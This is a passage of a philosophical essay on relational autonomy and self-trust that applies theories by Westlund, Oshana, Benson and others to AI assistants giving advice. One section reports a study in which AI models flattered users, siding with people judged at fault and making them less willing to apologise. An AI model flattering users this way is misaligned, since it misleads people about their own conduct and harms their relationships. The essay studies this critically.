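The test is risky to apply because somebody has to decide how much confidence a person deserves, and Benson's physician thought he was doing that. An adviser can reduce the risk by giving people ways to check for themselves. If a woman doubts that she can understand her lease, he could ask her what she thinks a clause means before he explains it. She will then find out whether she was right without relying on his opinion of her ability. He should also limit any assessment of her judgement to the subject they are discussing, since someone who misreads leases may be an excellent judge of her own children.

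Accurate criticism can also weaken a person's trust in her own judgement. Allen points out that constantly bringing up a person's real faults, as if she could never change them, can disable her ability to evaluate herself. An adviser can tell a man that he interrupts people and still leave him thinking that he could stop.

### The *Science* study of sycophancy

Most AI assistants are more likely to inflate a person's confidence than to weaken it. Allen argues that flattery can do the same kind of damage as gaslighting. He imagines a supervisor who gets an insecure employee to do a menial job by regularly telling him he is the only person in the department who can do it right. At first the employee only loses the desire to examine himself critically, but Allen thinks he may eventually lose the ability to do so.

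*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often AI models flatter people and how this affects them. The researchers looked at approval of users themselves, which a model can give even while disagreeing with what they say. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can flatter her by replying that she did what was right for her.

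The team tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature, and the models approved 47% of the time.

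The comparison on the Reddit posts is a little unfair to the models, because the posts were chosen so that the human rate of approval was zero. A single friend might have sided with some of these people too. The models are also several generations old, and current assistants may flatter more or less than they did, but the findings about people will probably hold up longer.

Those results come from three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the forum had judged the poster at fault, then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model over eight turns.

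In all three, people who received approval felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels. In the live conversations, ratings of being in the right were about 25% higher with the flattering model, and willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

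The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the model's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". The effects on judgement remained after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they are not confined to a few vulnerable users.

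The experiments don't fully show that flattery made anyone more confident than they should have been. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from critical replies that made people less sure of themselves. In the live conversations, nobody could establish who had been at fault. Some participants may have been treated badly, and for them the critical model may have been the one that was wrong. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of unjustified confidence because forum users had at least judged who was at fault, though the participants were only playing a part.

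A person can feel sure of a verdict without trusting her own judgement. A woman who brings every quarrel to an assistant and is always told she was right may become surer of each verdict but less willing to reach one alone. Participants wanted to return to the flattering model, which fits this pattern, but a single conversation is too short to reveal it.

### Why a rule against steering misses flattery

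An assistant that approves of whatever its users have done changes what they believe about themselves and what they do next. It still meets the strict standard of non-steering because, like the flatterer who praised whichever plan the teacher mentioned last, it has no agenda and favors none of their goals.

Suppose a married couple quarrel about money, and each describes the quarrel separately to the same assistant, which sympathises with both. Each comes away surer of being right and less inclined to apologise, although the assistant has favoured neither spouse and neither view about money. Someone who checked thousands of such conversations for a bias towards saving or spending would find none.

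The ideal of non-steering forbids manipulation, so it rules out flattery like that of the supervisor, who wants a menial job done. It less clearly rules out flattery by a model that agrees with people because users gave agreeable replies higher ratings in training. Requiring the assistant to have no effect on people would cover this case, but it would also rule out honest criticism, since the critical replies in the experiments affected people too.

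An assistant that declines to take a view can still influence a person's judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. A man who describes shouting at his daughter and receives a balanced list of considerations may well conclude that he did little wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec needs its separate warning about sycophancy because the rule against agendas wouldn't cover it.

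A partner can also protect people by helping them judge how far to trust him. On Hinchman and Westlund's account, a trustworthy partner takes some responsibility for whether the other person's trust in him is reasonable, and doesn't leave her to find all the signs of his unreliability alone. For an AI assistant, a general label saying that it is an AI is probably not enough. In one of the experiments, participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but its approval swayed them just as much. Telling a user that the assistant has heard only her side of a quarrel gives her something more specific to correct for, though the experiments didn't test such warnings.

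### Affirmation that helps

Approval from an AI can help people feel supported. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions among people who had turned to chatbots with loneliness, distress and questions about the meaning of life. These users valued validation, and also being able to talk anonymously at any hour without burdening anyone or being judged. Some used the chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations. The discussions also contained worries about dependency and about validation that fed delusions. Because the study relied on what people chose to post, it could show that users felt helped but not whether their judgement had improved.

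Anna's case suggests how to reconcile these reports with the *Science* study. She needed someone to accept that she was grieving and that her grief made sense, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured approval of what people had done. An assistant can take someone's feelings seriously and still give them a reason to reconsider their conduct. For example, it can tell a man that it understands why he was frightened about the rent, and also that he shouldn't have read his flatmate's messages.

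In the experiments, the researchers also varied the style of the replies. Warm, human-sounding replies and flat, mechanical ones did not differ significantly in their effect on how far people felt in the right or whether they would make amends. Both outcomes depended on whether the reply endorsed the action. So making an assistant colder would not make it less sycophantic, and it can probably be kind without making people overconfident, as long as it is clear about what they did.

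Flattery can resemble the treatment Anna received. If a woman thinks she has done wrong and is told that she did what was right for her, her moral judgement has been dismissed. If this keeps happening, she may feel less guilty but also take her own conscience less seriously. The assistant would do better to ask what she thinks she did wrong. She may be right, and if she isn't, she is more likely to find out by explaining it than by being reassured.

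### Whether this is only about mental health

A sceptic might accept all of this but deny that it concerns autonomy, because confidence and a sense of worth could be good for people, as sleep is, without being part of self-government. Sarah Buss comes close to this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people are self-governing by default and lose this only when an affliction, such as severe pain, anxiety or depression, distorts their reasoning. On her view, the physician's wife has impaired autonomy only if she has such an affliction.

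The objection has some force against McLeod, who treats optimism about one's own moral integrity as part of autonomy. In Allen's example, Friedrich believes that he is a hopeless misfit who could never explain himself to others, and he decides to become a hermit. He can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, and he always meant to withdraw if society became unbearable. He may be miserable, but it is hard to deny that the decision is his. Benson's account seems to imply that it isn't, because Friedrich doesn't think he could answer for himself to others.

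A person can have self-trust without mental health, or mental health without self-trust. A depressed woman may know what she thinks of her job and act on it. A cheerful, healthy woman may do whatever her sister advises because she has never thought her own opinion worth much. The participants who became less willing to apologise after eight turns with a flattering model were not ill either. Allen's narrower position, that self-esteem matters to autonomy because people need it to use their powers of deliberation, is probably the most defensible. It explains why the physician's wife is worse off than Friedrich, who has a low opinion of himself but can still examine it.

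An adviser who regards self-distrust as a symptom will tend to reassure the person or send her to a therapist, and sometimes he should. But the wife in Benson's example lost her confidence because a man who cared about her mistook her way of reacting to things for a medical condition. An assistant that answered every hesitant message by suggesting professional help could lead people to see their own reactions as symptoms. If a woman writes that she is probably being silly but her new boss makes her uneasy, the assistant should first ask what the boss has done.

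## Whether the person can answer for their commitments

When an assistant asks a woman what her boss has done, it treats her as someone who may have a reason for her unease and can explain it. The philosopher Andrea Westlund bases her theory of autonomy on exchanges like this. She holds that people govern themselves only if they are disposed to hold themselves answerable to outside critics for the commitments that guide their actions. Westlund calls this disposition answerability. A person who has it feels she owes a response when someone fairly questions how she lives.

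*Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (Benson, 2011), a symposium commentary on this approach, broadly supports it. Benson has a similar theory. According to *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy* (Pisani, 2024), he thinks people make their actions their own by claiming the authority to speak for them when others might criticise them. People rarely make this claim explicitly. A woman can authorise her husband to deal with the bank just by treating him as entitled to, and she can authorise herself to speak for her actions by acting as the person to ask about them, which requires her to consider herself worth hearing.

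In Benson's version, if a religious leader pressures a man into doing something he doesn't want to do, the man can later make the action autonomous by defending it. Benson accepts this odd consequence, but Pisani finds it hard to reconcile with the idea of self-government. Westlund doesn't make the same claim, because she focuses on how open people are to challenge while they hold a commitment.

### Being gripped by a commitment

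Westlund wanted a principled way to distinguish people who govern their own reasoning from those who are controlled by it. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a person's long-term policies speak for her because they hold her life together over time. In her comment for the symposium, Natalie Stoljar illustrates the difficulty with a woman who is depressed about her weight and adopts an exercise regime. The regime helps to organise her life, so on Bratman's view she governs herself when she follows it. Westlund thinks the natural response is that the depression is speaking, not the woman. People say much the same about a man who only ever wants what his mother wants.

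Westlund's explanation is that neither of them responds to challenge. Depression makes a person's conclusions resistant to objections, so it makes no difference when a friend points out that the woman is already thin. Westlund thinks it would be too strict to require people to have examined every desire they act on, since nobody has. But like Christman's reviewer, she finds a purely hypothetical test too weak. An answerable person may not have examined a commitment yet, but she is ready to do so when a critic gives her reason to. The critic can also be imagined, such as a dead parent whose objections she can easily predict.

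### Deep deference

In a 2003 article, Westlund imagines a friend asking the Deferential Wife why she has agreed to move for her husband's job when the move will disrupt her own life. In Lee's (2022) retelling in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, the wife struggles to answer, and finally says that she just wants him to have what he wants. Westlund calls this deep deference, because the wife's only reasons for deferring are themselves deferential. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, adds that such a person hears every challenge as addressed "through her to someone else". She is like a shop assistant who may know the returns policy by heart but doesn't think it is hers to defend when a customer asks her to justify it.

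Westlund contrasts the wife with an Anti-Feminist, whom she considers autonomous. The Anti-Feminist also thinks women should put their own interests second and let their husbands decide. When someone questions this, she has a justification ready, perhaps from a religious community whose creed she shares, and she is willing to argue about it. Her critics may find her views appalling, but they can debate her.

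Lee questions whether the two women are very different. If the Anti-Feminist defers to her husband because the Bible tells her to, she may be as deeply deferential as the wife, only more articulate. Westlund replies that the Anti-Feminist is willing to keep answering for her commitments, whereas someone who could only repeat the verse would be in the same position as the wife. If a neighbour of the same faith reads the passage differently, the Anti-Feminist will consider that reading and explain what she thinks is wrong with it.

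Westlund makes a similar contrast in her 2009 article *Rethinking Relational Autonomy*, where she imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous, even if no argument ever convinces her, so answerability doesn't require winning the argument or conceding it.

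Being answerable doesn't require skill in argument either. Westlund points out that a deeply deferential person may be capable of examining objections and constructing arguments but lacks any sense that she ought to do so on her own behalf. A much less articulate woman who says "I don't know how to put it, but I'll think about what you said" may be fully answerable.

This distinction matters more now that people can get arguments from an AI assistant. If a woman asks one why she is right to leave her job, it will give her six good reasons within seconds, which she can repeat to her sister at dinner. She may have adopted them as her own. But if her sister questions the third reason and she checks her phone for a reply, she is treating the challenge as addressed to the assistant. Her deference is also harder to notice because the assistant has made her sound more articulate.

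### Neutral about ends but relational by definition

Westlund calls her theory formal, meaning content-neutral, so both fundamentalist women could keep living exactly as they do. She also calls it constitutively relational, because one cannot describe the disposition without mentioning other people. Being answerable means seeing oneself as "one reflective, responsible self among many", and as someone who could always talk a question through with another person.

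Westlund combined these two features in reply to John Christman. He had argued that any theory that makes relationships part of autonomy must be perfectionist, meaning that it treats some ways of living as better than others and worth promoting. If she is right, an adviser can accept that autonomy is partly a relation to others without having to promote particular ways of living.

### Christman's questioning machine

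In the symposium, Christman asked why autonomy should require answerability. One possible reason is that people have better grounds for their values after answering objections to them. But in that case, he observed, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the right questions in place of a person, and nothing would follow about how people should relate to one another. Another possible reason is that people ought to relate to one another as equals who owe each other explanations. Reasonable people disagree about that ideal, so a theory that relied on it would no longer be neutral.

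Christman therefore suggested treating answerability as a competence, the ability to examine one's reasons for holding any values. He didn't think it could determine which values are a person's own, because she may answer every question and return to the values she started with, which were hers all along. On this reading the theory stays neutral, but relationships matter only as a means, because many people need others to help them examine their values and some do not.

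Westlund gave up part of her position in response. She had sometimes written as if answerability made a desire truly a person's own, but she now agreed that a person can have autonomy without authenticity, or the reverse. She still denied that answerability is only an ability to weigh reasons, since a deeply deferential woman may have that ability. An answerable person also expects herself to respond to fair questions. Westlund thinks this makes answerability a relational competence, because people have expectations of one another, or of themselves when they are sensitive to what others may fairly ask.

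This reply seems to succeed against the idea that the wife merely reasons badly, but it is less successful in showing that autonomy requires another person to be present. Pisani objects that answering imaginary critics is reflection, not dialogue. Nobody would claim to have reached an agreement with a colleague after only imagining the discussion. If imaginary critics are enough, an autonomous person has to think of herself as answerable to others, but she may never speak to them.

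Christman's machine was a thought experiment in 2011, and many people now have something like it on their phones. An assistant can help a person examine her plans by asking good questions about them. It is less clear whether she can owe it an answer, and that may depend on whether an AI can itself be held to account.

### Benson's hidden values

Benson supports the general approach but doubts that it is neutral. Holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about such standards. Answering also requires the sense of competence and worth that the physician's wife lost. And since Westlund requires responses only to legitimate challenges, she needs some view of which challenges are legitimate. Benson doesn't regard any of this as a defect, because he thinks a theory can include such values and still leave room for people who reject liberal ideas of self-worth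 or live in far from ideal relationships.

Westlund replies that autonomous people need not believe in answerability as long as they have it. Someone might resent the suggestion that she ever owes anyone an explanation, yet still give a vigorous one. Similarly, theories like Frankfurt's don't require people to approve of reflective endorsement as a criterion for autonomy. Westlund also thinks people can argue about what makes a challenge legitimate, just as they argue about everything else.

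Westlund accepts that severe self-doubt could stop a person from answering for herself, but says that such doubt would undermine autonomy on almost any formal theory. She has come to doubt that there is a sharp line between formal and weakly substantive theories. She also resists making a particular attitude to oneself a requirement for autonomy. A woman who puts her husband's interests before her own lacks self-worth in one sense, but has it in another if she is proud of serving him well. Westlund prefers to say that answerability is itself a form of self-respect.

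Benson seems to have the stronger argument, and Westlund comes close to agreeing with him. Inviting the novice nun to give her reasons isn't quite neutral, but it is much closer to neutral than telling her to leave the convent.

### Rocha's objection about oppression

James Rocha, also writing in the symposium, thinks the theory counts too many people as autonomous. It would include a woman living under the Taliban who has absorbed its view of women so deeply that she can defend it against anyone. Rocha argues that absorbing the view this deeply is itself the harm done to her, because an outside process has turned her own values against her. She doesn't feel harmed, so it is very hard to explain what the harm is without saying that she has lost some autonomy.

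His other example is Clayton Bigsby, a character played by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is blind, has written many books defending white supremacy, and doesn't know that he is black. Rocha thinks Westlund would have to call him autonomous even after he finds out, since he could go on defending his views. Rocha answers the worry that denying people's autonomy disrespects them by basing respect on the capacity for autonomy, which Bigsby has. He therefore thinks we should reason with Bigsby and not coerce or brainwash him, because Bigsby can only become autonomous by changing his own mind.

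Westlund replies that Bigsby is not answerable, because he is so sure of his arguments that he cannot consider that he might be mistaken. Answerability requires a certain humility, by which she means being open to the possibility that one cannot defend some of one's commitments. Without it, a person might enjoy debate and still never engage with what her critics say. Westlund adds that oppression may destroy answerability more often than her article suggested. She still partly disagrees with Rocha, because she thinks that a woman who really holds herself answerable for sexist values governs herself, even if those values harm her in other ways.

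Requiring humility improves the theory, but it makes the condition harder to meet and harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who have embraced an oppressive norm can often explain it confidently. Benson's student could probably talk fluently about why her appearance matters. To know whether she is answerable, we would also have to know whether she could seriously consider that it matters less than she believes. Some religious people would reject the suggestion that they might be wrong about God. Westlund's definition leaves them some room to qualify, since someone can admit that she may be unable to defend her faith in argument and still keep it.

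### People whom nobody challenges

Stoljar's comment in the symposium raises a different problem. A disposition to answer shows itself only when somebody asks, and people living under an oppressive ideology may rarely hear it questioned. If a woman in that position counts as autonomous because she would respond to a challenge that never comes, Westlund's theory seems open to the complaint Westlund herself makes about hypothetical reflection, that no actual reflection need take place. Stoljar also asks how the disposition could develop. People acquire it through education, open debate and contact with other points of view, so girls kept out of school may never get it. For them, Westlund's condition could be harder to meet than a requirement to reflect on their preferences.

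Westlund thinks that most cultures are complicated enough to offer some basis for criticism. Where there is none, she accepts that a person can be answerable but unchallenged. Unlike someone who isn't answerable, this person is open to rethinking her values. Westlund points out that most of us hold some deep values that nobody has ever questioned, and that this alone doesn't make them any less our own. Many people, for example, have never had to explain why they would visit a dying parent.

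That is a reasonable answer about whether the unchallenged woman is autonomous now, but it leaves Stoljar's question about development largely open, and that question probably matters more for an adviser. Someone who never has to explain herself gets little practice at it and may stop thinking she should. An assistant that agrees with everything its user says could put her in this position even in an open society, if she talks to it about her life more than to anyone else.

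### Being responsible without being autonomous

Stoljar later developed a more basic objection in *Answerability* (2018). She argues that Westlund's theory responds to an "agency dilemma". Severely constraining circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but saying so seems to erase their agency and disrespect what they value. Westlund avoids the dilemma by allowing that people in such circumstances can still be autonomous if they are answerable. Stoljar thinks this is unnecessary, because a person can be morally responsible for what she does, and can act from a point of view that is truly hers, without being autonomous. Answerability may be enough for responsibility, but Stoljar thinks it isn't enough for autonomy.

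Marina Oshana makes a similar distinction. Radoilska (2022), in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, quotes her view that a submissive person can be a competent subject of moral address even though he isn't autonomous. We might blame a man for neglecting his children on his guru's orders, and expect him to explain himself, without thinking that he runs his own life.

According to Pisani, Westlund presents answerability as a necessary part of autonomy and takes no position on whether it is sufficient, so she could accept some of this. But her verdict on the Anti-Feminist suggests that autonomy requires little else. A wife with no money of her own may sincerely give excellent reasons for obeying her husband and still have nowhere else to go. Whether that makes her less autonomous or only less free depends on whether having real options is part of governing oneself.

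### When asking for reasons does harm

Lee discusses a patient called Betty, described by the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg. Betty refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life, and she seemed to find it unreasonable to be asked why. She had chosen a largely solitary life and apparently saw little value in debating her highly articulate doctors. Westlund concluded that Betty was not governing herself in this decision but was in the grip of the values of independence and opposition to authority.

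This verdict seems harsh, because Betty's silence could have had other causes. She may have answered for her commitments to herself, or to someone she trusted, but refused to do so in front of the doctors. Schellenberg warns that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to feel threatened by demands for justification. People who have had to explain themselves to landlords, benefits officers and the police can reasonably hear "Why do you want that?" as the start of a refusal.

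The law supports Betty. Radoilska cites an English ruling from 1997 that a mentally competent patient may refuse treatment "for no reason at all", even if she may die. Radoilska takes this to show that, on some conceptions of self-government, people don't have to account to anyone for some of their choices. The ruling doesn't refute Westlund, since a right to refuse can protect people who are gripped by a value as well as people who govern themselves. But it does mean an adviser may not make help or acceptance of a decision conditional on hearing a good reason.

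In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that a person's authority over her choices depends partly on whether others recognise her as having it, and that silencing and failures of uptake compromise her autonomy. If a patient says no and the staff treat it as confusion, for example, she has spoken but hasn't managed to refuse. Repeated requests for reasons can have the same effect. If the doctors ask Betty why again every morning, they haven't accepted that she made a decision, so they are no longer inviting her to explain it.

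### What makes a challenge legitimate

Westlund responds to these worries by arguing that people owe answers only to legitimate challenges. Lee explains that Westlund sets two conditions for legitimacy. The first, which Westlund calls relational situatedness, is that the critic must have a relationship with the person that makes sense of the question, for instance as a neighbour or a fellow member of the moral community. It must be clear why the person's reasons matter to the critic, in a way that the critic can reasonably expect to matter to the person. The second is that the challenge must be sensitive to context in the kind of response it invites and tolerates. A person can show that she has taken a challenge seriously by saying she will think about it, reflecting in private, or trying to repair or end the relationship.

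By this standard, Betty's doctors were entitled to raise the matter, but they needed to be willing to accept a brief answer. They could have told her what worried them, let her think about it alone overnight, and heard her answer in the morning.

An AI assistant's standing to question people has to come mainly from what they ask it, since it is not anyone's neighbour. A man who asks for help deciding whether to emigrate has invited questions about why he wants to go, but a man who asks to convert pounds to euros has not, even if the assistant could guess that he is leaving his wife. Westlund's *Answerability Without Blame?* also distinguishes blame as an attitude from blaming as something people do in speech, and an adviser can ask someone to account for a decision without either.

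Westlund's point about humility also seems to imply that a critic should be open to the answer. An assistant that hears a good reply to its objection and then repeats the objection in gentler words isn't open in this way.

### Challenge and polite silence

The theory suggests asking whether a conversation partner treats the person as someone who can give reasons and invites her to give them.

Suppose a widow tells an assistant that she is giving most of her savings to her church and asks how to arrange the transfer. The assistant could say that the decision is hers to make, and then list the steps. Or it could list the steps and ask what she would live on if her roof needed replacing. She might answer that the congregation looked after her through two years of illness and would do so again. Or she might realise that she hadn't thought about the roof, and keep back ten thousand pounds.

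The question about the roof may well influence her. If the assistant asked it only because it was trained to favour prudence, it also failed the standard of strict non-steering. But by asking, the assistant still treated her as someone with reasons, and either answer would have been her own. Telling her that only she can decide, though true and respectful in tone, gives her no occasion to explain her decision.

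Polite silence can also be a way of giving up on someone. Families sometimes nod along when a grandfather says he is going to sue the council, because they no longer expect him to follow an argument. If he notices, he is unlikely to feel respected. OpenAI's original reply to the flat-earther had the same weakness.

But silence doesn't always fail the test. A bank clerk who arranges the widow's transfer without comment may assume that she has her reasons and think they are none of his business. Users can't tell which kind of silence they are getting from an assistant, so the assistant would often do better to say, "I have one concern about this, if you'd like to hear it." The widow can then decline to hear it without having to defend herself.

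A partner can still misuse this test to steer people. If he asks hard questions of widows who give to churches but never of widows who give to universities, each conversation may look fair even as churches lose donations. As with White's genetic counsellors, the remedy is to ask equally hard questions of the people he agrees with.

The test also restrains advisers who suspect that someone's wishes are not really her own. Lee argues that nobody should conclude this without first asking the person for her reasons, because failing to ask is disrespectful and likely to produce mistakes. She imagines Jane, a contented housewife who resents being told that her preferences are a textbook case of internalised oppression. Lee doesn't think Jane's answers would settle the matter. She rejects Westlund's view that answerability is part of what autonomy is, and warns that an articulate person can hide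 the effects of oppression, even from herself. But Lee thinks the burden of proof should be high for anyone who denies that Jane is autonomous.

Lee cites research on women who campaign against abortion to show that asking is worthwhile. Many describe feeling ambivalent about pregnancy, or resisting it, before they embraced it as part of being a woman. Some had identified with liberal feminism and had to view that commitment critically before they could give it up. The women also argue that legal abortion weakens the pressure on men to support the children they father. An adviser might disagree with all of this, but he would be wrong about many of these women if he assumed they had never questioned the roles they grew up with.

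## Power, real options and the danger of paternalism

Marina Oshana holds that people are autonomous only if they have actual power over the choices that shape their lives. Someone may think clearly, trust herself and have adopted her values freely while other people decide what happens to her. On Oshana's theory, a wife who can defend her obedience against every critic still doesn't govern herself if she has nowhere else to go.

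### Oshana's Taliban Woman

Oshana's best-known example is a woman in Afghanistan under Taliban rule before 2001. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes her as having embraced a subservient role that she believes the Quran requires, perhaps because it suits her spiritual values or gives her a sense of worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she may not earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and has no say in her daughters' schooling. She can travel only with a male relative and with permission, and any show of independence will bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana concludes that the woman isn't autonomous, however sincerely she embraces this life, because it continues only as long as other people want it to.

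Oshana says much the same about the Deferential Wife, who she thinks lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. Strongly substantive theorists locate the problem in what the wife wants. Hill thinks she makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as an equal. Babbitt thinks she is so deeply mistaken about her own interests that sound reasoning, full information and a vivid imagination wouldn't correct her. She would need something like a conversion, after which servility no longer defined who she was. On either view she could become autonomous by changing her mind, but on Oshana's view even a complete change of mind would make her no more autonomous if she still had no money and no say in where she lived.

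The reverse case is a newly released prisoner who thinks clearly and would rather go back. On Oshana's theory, his wish doesn't make him less autonomous, because nobody is now running his life. He would lose his autonomy only by returning to prison. The theory is neutral about what people want, but not about the conditions they live in. An adviser who accepted Babbitt's theory would try to change how the wife sees herself, whereas one who accepted Oshana's would ask about her circumstances, such as whose name is on the bank account.

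It is less obvious why self-government should require power over alternatives that a person doesn't want. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right, as she wishes, and the instructor lets her, but he would have taken over if she had tried to go anywhere else. She has one kind of control, because her steering causes the turn, but lacks another, because she couldn't have made the car go elsewhere. Oshana thinks autonomy requires both kinds. Christman could reply that the driver governs herself and merely lacks some freedom.

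Intuitions about single choices don't settle this, but Oshana is mainly concerned with whole lives. She can allow that an enslaved man makes some choices of his own, such as which song to sing, while denying that he is an autonomous person. That seems a reasonable use of "autonomous". If someone needs another person's permission for every important decision, it is natural to say that the other person governs her, even if he always grants it.

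The theory still has awkward results. In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) notes the complaint that accounts like Oshana's make many of us much less autonomous than people usually suppose. Such accounts also seem unfair to rebels, such as the "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" Meyers describes, who thrive on defying social norms. A woman who ran a secret school for girls under the Taliban would have had very little power over her circumstances, but many people would consider her a model of self-government. Oshana can say that she has the character of an autonomous person without the control, which is accurate but leaves out what people admire in her.

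### Wanting less because less is available

Having few or oppressive options can also change what people want, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. In Jon Elster's example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he didn't want them anyway. Elster distinguishes this from learning, because the fox doesn't discover anything about the grapes. The fox drops the desire, without realising it, to escape the discomfort of wanting something he can't have.

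Human cases are harder to classify. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a violent husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with once they had left their own families and depended on men. Her case differs from the fox's because she never decided that she didn't mind being hit. She may have stopped expecting anything better. She may also have judged correctly that a woman with no income would suffer more if she left, and an outsider may not be able to tell lowered hopes from good judgement.

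An observer can also misjudge what someone wants. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses an American student who performed in violent, degrading pornography and said the work had given her back her agency. The reasons she gave were strength, independence and being in control, though an observer could easily conclude that she had learned to want subordination. Martin argues that women like her pursue the right value through the limited and damaging means their culture offers. If that is correct, telling her to value her independence would only repeat what she already believed. It would be more useful to ask where else she might find the control she wanted.

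### The charge of perfectionism

Oshana's released prisoner may want whatever he likes, so she avoids the charge critics make against strongly substantive theorists, that they confuse self-government with choosing correctly. Christman argues that she still brings in an ideal indirectly, because only a fairly egalitarian society provides the conditions she requires. Her theory therefore implies that people can't be autonomous in any other kind of society, even if they have thought about equality and rejected it.

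In Oshana's version of the case of the monk, his superiors control his daily life, but each year he may decide whether to stay. She holds that he isn't autonomous in the meantime, though he could become so by leaving. Christman fears that such verdicts deprive people of their standing in a democracy, which is supposed to listen to its citizens as people who can speak for themselves. Others might discount what the monk says about obedience, even though he chose it knowingly.

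Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense, but adds that our commitment to autonomy is defeasible, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. The monk may therefore have chosen well in giving up some autonomy for God. This makes the verdict on him much less insulting, but it leaves open whether he also loses the protection against interference that usually comes with autonomy.

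### Holroyd's argument about interference

Jules Holroyd (2009), in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that theories like Oshana's, which make standing in certain social relations a necessary condition of autonomy, cannot do one of the concept's main jobs, which is to identify people who should be safe from hard paternalism. Holroyd uses "hard paternalism" to mean overriding a competent person's decision for her own good, when she would still object if she knew more and thought for longer.

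Imagine two sisters, Ruth and Nora, who refuse the same operation. They understand it equally well and give the same reasons. Ruth lives alone on a good salary, while Nora lives with a brother who controls her money and decides when she may go out. Ruth may be autonomous on Oshana's theory, but Nora isn't. If autonomy is what protects patients from an overbearing surgeon, the surgeon has less reason to respect Nora's refusal than Ruth's. Yet in both cases, overriding the refusal would be wrong because the patient can make the decision herself. It seems perverse that Nora should lose this protection because her brother already makes too many decisions for her.

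Holroyd points out that this objection is broader than Christman's, which applies only when the required relations have values built into them. Even if a theorist found a relation that was entirely neutral between ways of life, some competent people would lack it and so lose their protection.

Oshana replies that people who lack autonomy can still have a right to it, including a right to be heard, and that liberty gives further grounds for limiting interference. Nora's refusal would then be as binding as Ruth's. This resembles the distinction between basic and ideal autonomy. Holroyd thinks there are good reasons to keep the protective use of the concept, but the division is workable for an adviser, provided he never treats a shortfall in ideal autonomy as a reason to ignore someone's decision. Oshana herself departs from the division when she writes that strong paternalistic intervention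 is sometimes necessary to preserve autonomy that a competent person's own conduct threatens.

### Narayan on bargaining with patriarchy

Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) illustrates what such an intervention might miss. She thinks that Western discussions of women in other cultures tend to imagine one of two figures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys only because she is forced to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" agrees with everything her culture asks of her. The Pirzada women she discusses, who belong to a Sufi community in India, live largely secluded at home and veil in public, but they resemble neither figure.

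The women complain a lot about the burqa. It makes them giddy in hot weather and they trip into drains, and some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They recognise that seclusion has limited their schooling and their knowledge of the world, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many also regard the veil as part of who they are and would feel exposed without it. Others find it useful, because a woman can go out in a hurry without changing her old clothes, or tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and walk past him unrecognised on the way to the cinema. The women also have a stake in their reputations and their elders' approval.

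Narayan describes this as bargaining with patriarchy. The women choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, and they lack the power to take only the parts they want. Most people's choices are like this to some extent. A man who takes a well-paid job in a dull town has also chosen a bundle, although he probably had more alternatives. Narayan wants feminists to notice both the constraint and the choice. She thinks, for example, that some women she knew in India who gave in to pressure to accept arranged marriages had a clear and realistic idea of what they were agreeing to.

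She concludes that widening women's options is very different, morally and politically, from forcing them to give up a practice. Education, jobs and protection from violence increase both their liberty and autonomy. Compulsory unveiling reduces their liberty for the sake of autonomy they might acquire. To make American readers feel the difference, she asks them to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces.

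### Khader on Lydia's dilemma

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Serene Khader (2020) adds a worry about advice to the one about interference. Feminists' intuitions about autonomy conflict, so she proposes judging a theory partly by what would follow from using it. Feminists want the concept to describe a kind of character worth developing and to set limits on paternalism. Khader argues that a theory that makes good social conditions part of autonomy does both badly.

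Her target is narrower than her title suggests. She criticises Oshana, Catriona Mackenzie, Maud Gauthier-Chung and Stoljar's more recent work. She exempts theories on which relationships only help to produce autonomy, such as Friedman's and Meyers's. She also exempts Westlund's theory, provided that answerability doesn't require an actual questioner.

Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Her colleagues expect her to straighten her hair, keep a certain figure, dress expensively and be very agreeable. If she complies, people think she is more competent, white colleagues are less likely to see her as hostile, and she may get better cases and promotions. Complying also takes time and money, requires her to hide her feelings, and may reinforce what people expect of women like her.

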